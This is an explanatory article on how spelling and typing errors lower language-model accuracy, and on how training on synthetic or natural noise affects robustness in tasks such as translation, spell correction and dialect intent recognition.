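People seldom mistype the first letter of a word, which seems to matter most to models, so human errors should do less harm than errors spread evenly over a word. A test that picks each letter equally often changes the first letter of "beautiful" one time in nine, so it probably overstates the harm from ordinary typing. A test that never changes the first or last letter leaves out both the rare, harmful errors at the start of a word and the common ones at the end.

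### Frequency times cost

The expected harm from one typing error is

H = Σ fₜ × dₜ

where fₜ is the share of errors that are of type t, and dₜ is the accuracy drop that one error of that type causes. Each product fₜ × dₜ is the contribution of one edit type.

The next table shows the measured shares multiplied by the average drops over five tasks for the three transformers in Moradi and Samwald's test. The last three columns give the resulting contributions in points.

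| Edit type | Drop from one error | Search queries | Physical keyboards | Mobile devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 13.2 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Deletion | 13.1 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Transposition | 12.5 | 1.3 | – | – |
| Insertion | 11.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

Substitutions come first with all three sets of shares, but the order of insertions and deletions changes. With the search-query shares, insertions move from last place to second because they are nearly twice as common as deletions, and this order holds for each of the five tasks. With the mobile-device shares, insertions are last again.

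The mix of error types hardly affects the total drop, because each type lowers the score by a similar amount. With any of the three sets, one error lowers it by between 12.5 and 13 points. The number of errors matters much more. Mobile users left 2.3% of characters wrong, about twice the rate on physical keyboards, so a 50-character question would contain 1.2 errors on average if typed on a mobile device and 0.6 if typed on a physical keyboard.

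A rarer type of error can do as much total harm as a common one if each instance is harmful enough. Deletions would have to do 1.85 times as much harm per error as insertions to match them in the search-query column. In the Korean test they did 1.84 times as much, although the Korean mix of errors may differ from the English one. In school mathematics, GPT-5.4 lost 15 points with transpositions and 4 with keyboard substitutions. Multiplying these losses by the search-query shares gives 1.6 for both, so transpositions do as much harm as the more common substitutions.

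The example is limited because the drops and the shares come from different kinds of error. Moradi and Samwald inserted random letters and never put them at the end of a word, where people make many of their mistakes. A better estimate would use drops measured with human errors, separately for each type and position. The formula also doesn't apply to a worst-case search, because an attacker picks errors for their effect, regardless of how often people make them.

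### Three sources of errors, one model

Zhao and colleagues tested how much the source of the errors matters by giving one Gemma model with 4 billion parameters three kinds of corrupted text. The first kind had the four edit types without regard to the keyboard, and the second came from MulTypo, which takes the keyboard into account. For the third, they replaced words with versions from WikiTypos, a collection of edits that people made on Wikipedia. These are the scores at a typo rate of 40%, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi:

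| Task | Unconstrained edits | Keyboard-aware edits | Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 48.8 | 49.3 | 50.2 |
| Reading test | 63.2 | 64.9 | 63.6 |
| Exam questions | 33.2 | 37.5 | 33.9 |
| Arithmetic | 26.0 | 42.7 | 36.2 |
| Translation | 30.2 | 31.4 | 28.1 |

The source of the edits matters most in arithmetic, where the model scored 26.0 with unconstrained edits, 42.7 with keyboard-aware ones and 36.2 with Wikipedia edits. With 250 problems in each language, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. In inference, the three scores are within 1.4 points of each other.

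Over five tasks and three typo rates, the model did best with MulTypo's keyboard-aware errors in 12 of the 15 comparisons, although Zhao and colleagues say that the effect of these errors generally lies between those of the other two kinds. In arithmetic, keyboard-aware errors and Wikipedia edits were about equally harmful at a typo rate of 10% (scores of 53.8 and 53.3), but at 70% the scores were 38.8 and 16.4. Tests with keyboard-aware errors may therefore underestimate the harm from real ones, at least in heavily damaged text. But some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, and no model could be expected to undo those.

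Zhao and colleagues suspect that unconstrained edits do more harm because the training data already contains realistic errors. Participants did find MulTypo's errors more realistic. In English, they judged 10 out of 15 sentences with its errors natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 with unconstrained errors. However, Zhao and colleagues did not examine any training data.

Two other explanations fit the same scores. First, a keyboard substitution could have replaced only a few possible characters, so a model that has learned the keyboard layout could correct it without having seen that particular misspelling. Second, MulTypo does not change numbers, but the unconstrained edits might. Zhao and colleagues describe those edits only as the same four operations without the keyboard layout. If they did change numbers, that alone could explain why the gap was largest in arithmetic.

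An older result supports the idea that earlier exposure to errors helps models cope with them. When Aspillaga and colleagues replaced every word of a passage with a recorded human misspelling, the models coped much better than with any of the four kinds of synthetic error. In the search queries, however, substitutions of all kinds were 3.6 times as common as transpositions, which counts against Aspillaga and colleagues' suggestion that transpositions did less harm than keyboard substitutions because people make them more often.

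A few examples in the prompt don't seem to have the same effect as training. Zhao and colleagues gave their models worked examples that also contained typos, with correct answers, but the models did not become more robust.

### Training translation models on errors

Experiments that add errors to the training text can test the effect of exposure directly. The clearest ones used translation models from the late 2010s, which were far smaller than current models and were trained on much less text.

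Belinkov and Bisk trained copies of a model that builds words from their letters, each copy on a different kind of noise. They then tested every copy on clean text, on transpositions, on keyboard substitutions and on natural errors, which came from Wikipedia edits and the writing of language learners. These are the BLEU scores for translation from German to English:

| Training text | Clean | Transpositions | Keyboard substitutions | Natural errors |
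|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Transpositions | 32.7 | 34.8 | 4.8 | 13.4 |
| Keyboard substitutions | 32.9 | 10.1 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Scrambled words, keyboard substitutions and natural errors | 31.3 | 30.9 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on one kind of error removed nearly all of the damage from that kind. The model trained on transpositions translated text with a transposition in every word of four or more letters as well as the model trained on clean text translated clean text. The drop that an edit type causes therefore depends heavily on the model's training.

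Training on synthetic noise hardly helped the model handle natural errors. Training on transpositions alone or keyboard substitutions alone slightly lowered its score on natural errors, and other synthetic noise, such as fully scrambled words, raised the score by at most 1.6 points. Only training that included natural errors raised it substantially, and part of that gain may come from memorization. Belinkov and Bisk drew the training and test errors from the same list, which covered just 1,344 German words, so the model had probably seen many of the test misspellings.

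They examined about 40 of the natural German errors to find out what their synthetic noise lacked. It had included neither misspellings based on the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" ("nevertheless"), which made up 34% of the sample, nor missing letters, which made up 32%.

Karpukhin and colleagues added deletions and insertions. Each word in the training text had a 60% chance of no error and a 10% chance of each of the four edit types. This raised the BLEU score on heavily misspelled German from 12.5 to 23.3 and lowered the score on clean text slightly, from 34.2 to 33.5.

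They also trained models on one edit type alone and on every combination of three:

| Edit type | Trained on this type only | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Insertion | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Transposition | 14.0 | 23.1 |
| Substitution | 12.0 | 20.2 |

Deletions were the most useful type by both measures. Training on them alone gave the largest gain, and leaving them out of the mix caused the largest drop, 8.4 points. Insertions came second. Substitutions gave no benefit alone, but leaving them out of the mix still caused a drop of 3.1 points. The amount of noise differs between the columns, since a single type affected 10% of words and three types together affected 30%. The French and Czech data showed the same trend.

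Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions helped because they shift the letters after them, which would force the model to rely less on exact distances. They also think this is why Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise had helped so little with natural errors.

A simpler explanation is that missing letters are common in natural errors, so training on deletions resembles the test. Separate scores for each natural error type would help decide between the two explanations. If training on deletions also improved translation of words with an extra letter, that would support the argument about shifted letters, but if it helped only with missing letters, frequency would be the better explanation.

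These gains measure how well training on one edit type prepares a model for a mixture of natural errors. They depend on the mixture as well as the type, so they can't rank the types by difficulty. A very harmful edit type could still be poor training data if people seldom make that error or if the synthetic version doesn't resemble the human one. For example, Karpukhin and colleagues replaced letters with random characters, while people tend to hit a nearby key or write a letter with a similar sound.

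The benefit was also much smaller at ordinary error rates. In the main German test, 39% of words contained an error. When only 2.4% did, the noise-trained model scored 33.0 and the clean model 32.7. On Reddit posts, training on noise made no clear difference, perhaps because informal text differs from standard text more in vocabulary and style than in spelling. A later translation study, *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024), still calls it an open question whether synthetic noise prepares models for natural errors.

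### How realistic the practice has to be

Kuznetsov and Urdiales compared realistic and random errors more directly by training two spelling correctors. One learned from errors that followed the types, letters and positions of those in their search logs, and the other from errors chosen evenly at random. The first corrected 56.8% of real search errors and the second 43.7%. On three collections of misspellings from other sources, the advantage shrank to 2 to 4 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from matching the errors of one group of users.

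Substituting neighbouring keys isn't enough to make synthetic errors realistic. *Domain specificity and data efficiency in typo tolerant spell checkers* compared training errors for a program that matches misspelled searches to product names. The program found the right product 62.4% of the time after training on random errors and 62.3% after training with substitutions limited to neighbouring keys. Training on the error patterns of real users raised this to between 64.0% and 65.1%. In the GitHub data, people often replaced a letter with one far away on the keyboard, as in "farward" for "forward".

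Tests with keyboard substitutions, including most of those in the earlier sections, measure the harm from slips of the finger. They leave out errors based on sound, which may be easier or harder for a model to undo.

### Dialects

Differences between dialects can resemble typing errors. The German word "sonnig" ("sunny") is "sunnig" in Swiss German, a single substitution that changes a German BERT model's tokens from "sonn" and "ig" to "sun" and "nig". Srivastava and Chiang (2023), in *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects*, tested whether training a model on text with random errors would help it process dialects absent from its training data.

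They fine-tuned the German model to recognise what a user wants, such as setting an alarm or hearing a weather forecast. Trained without noise, the model was right on 98% of requests in standard German, 75% in Swiss German and 60% in the dialect of South Tyrol. They then added four more copies of the training data, one for each edit type, with an error in every word. Accuracy was then 99% in standard German, 95% in Swiss German and 91% in South Tyrolean. It rose even in Dutch, a separate language, from 37% to 77%.

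The experiment doesn't show which edit type helped, because every noisy version of the training data contained all four in equal amounts. Repeating the experiment with one type at a time would be straightforward. The most helpful type might differ between dialects, since some mainly change letters and others drop them.

The noise did not help with two other tasks, identifying the topic of Moldovan news and the sentiment of Latin American tweets. Srivastava and Chiang suggest that requests often contain one or two words that indicate the answer, so recognising a respelled word is enough. The news stories and tweets contained fewer such words. The Spanish tweets also differed from the training text in whole words, which a model can't learn from training on single-letter errors.
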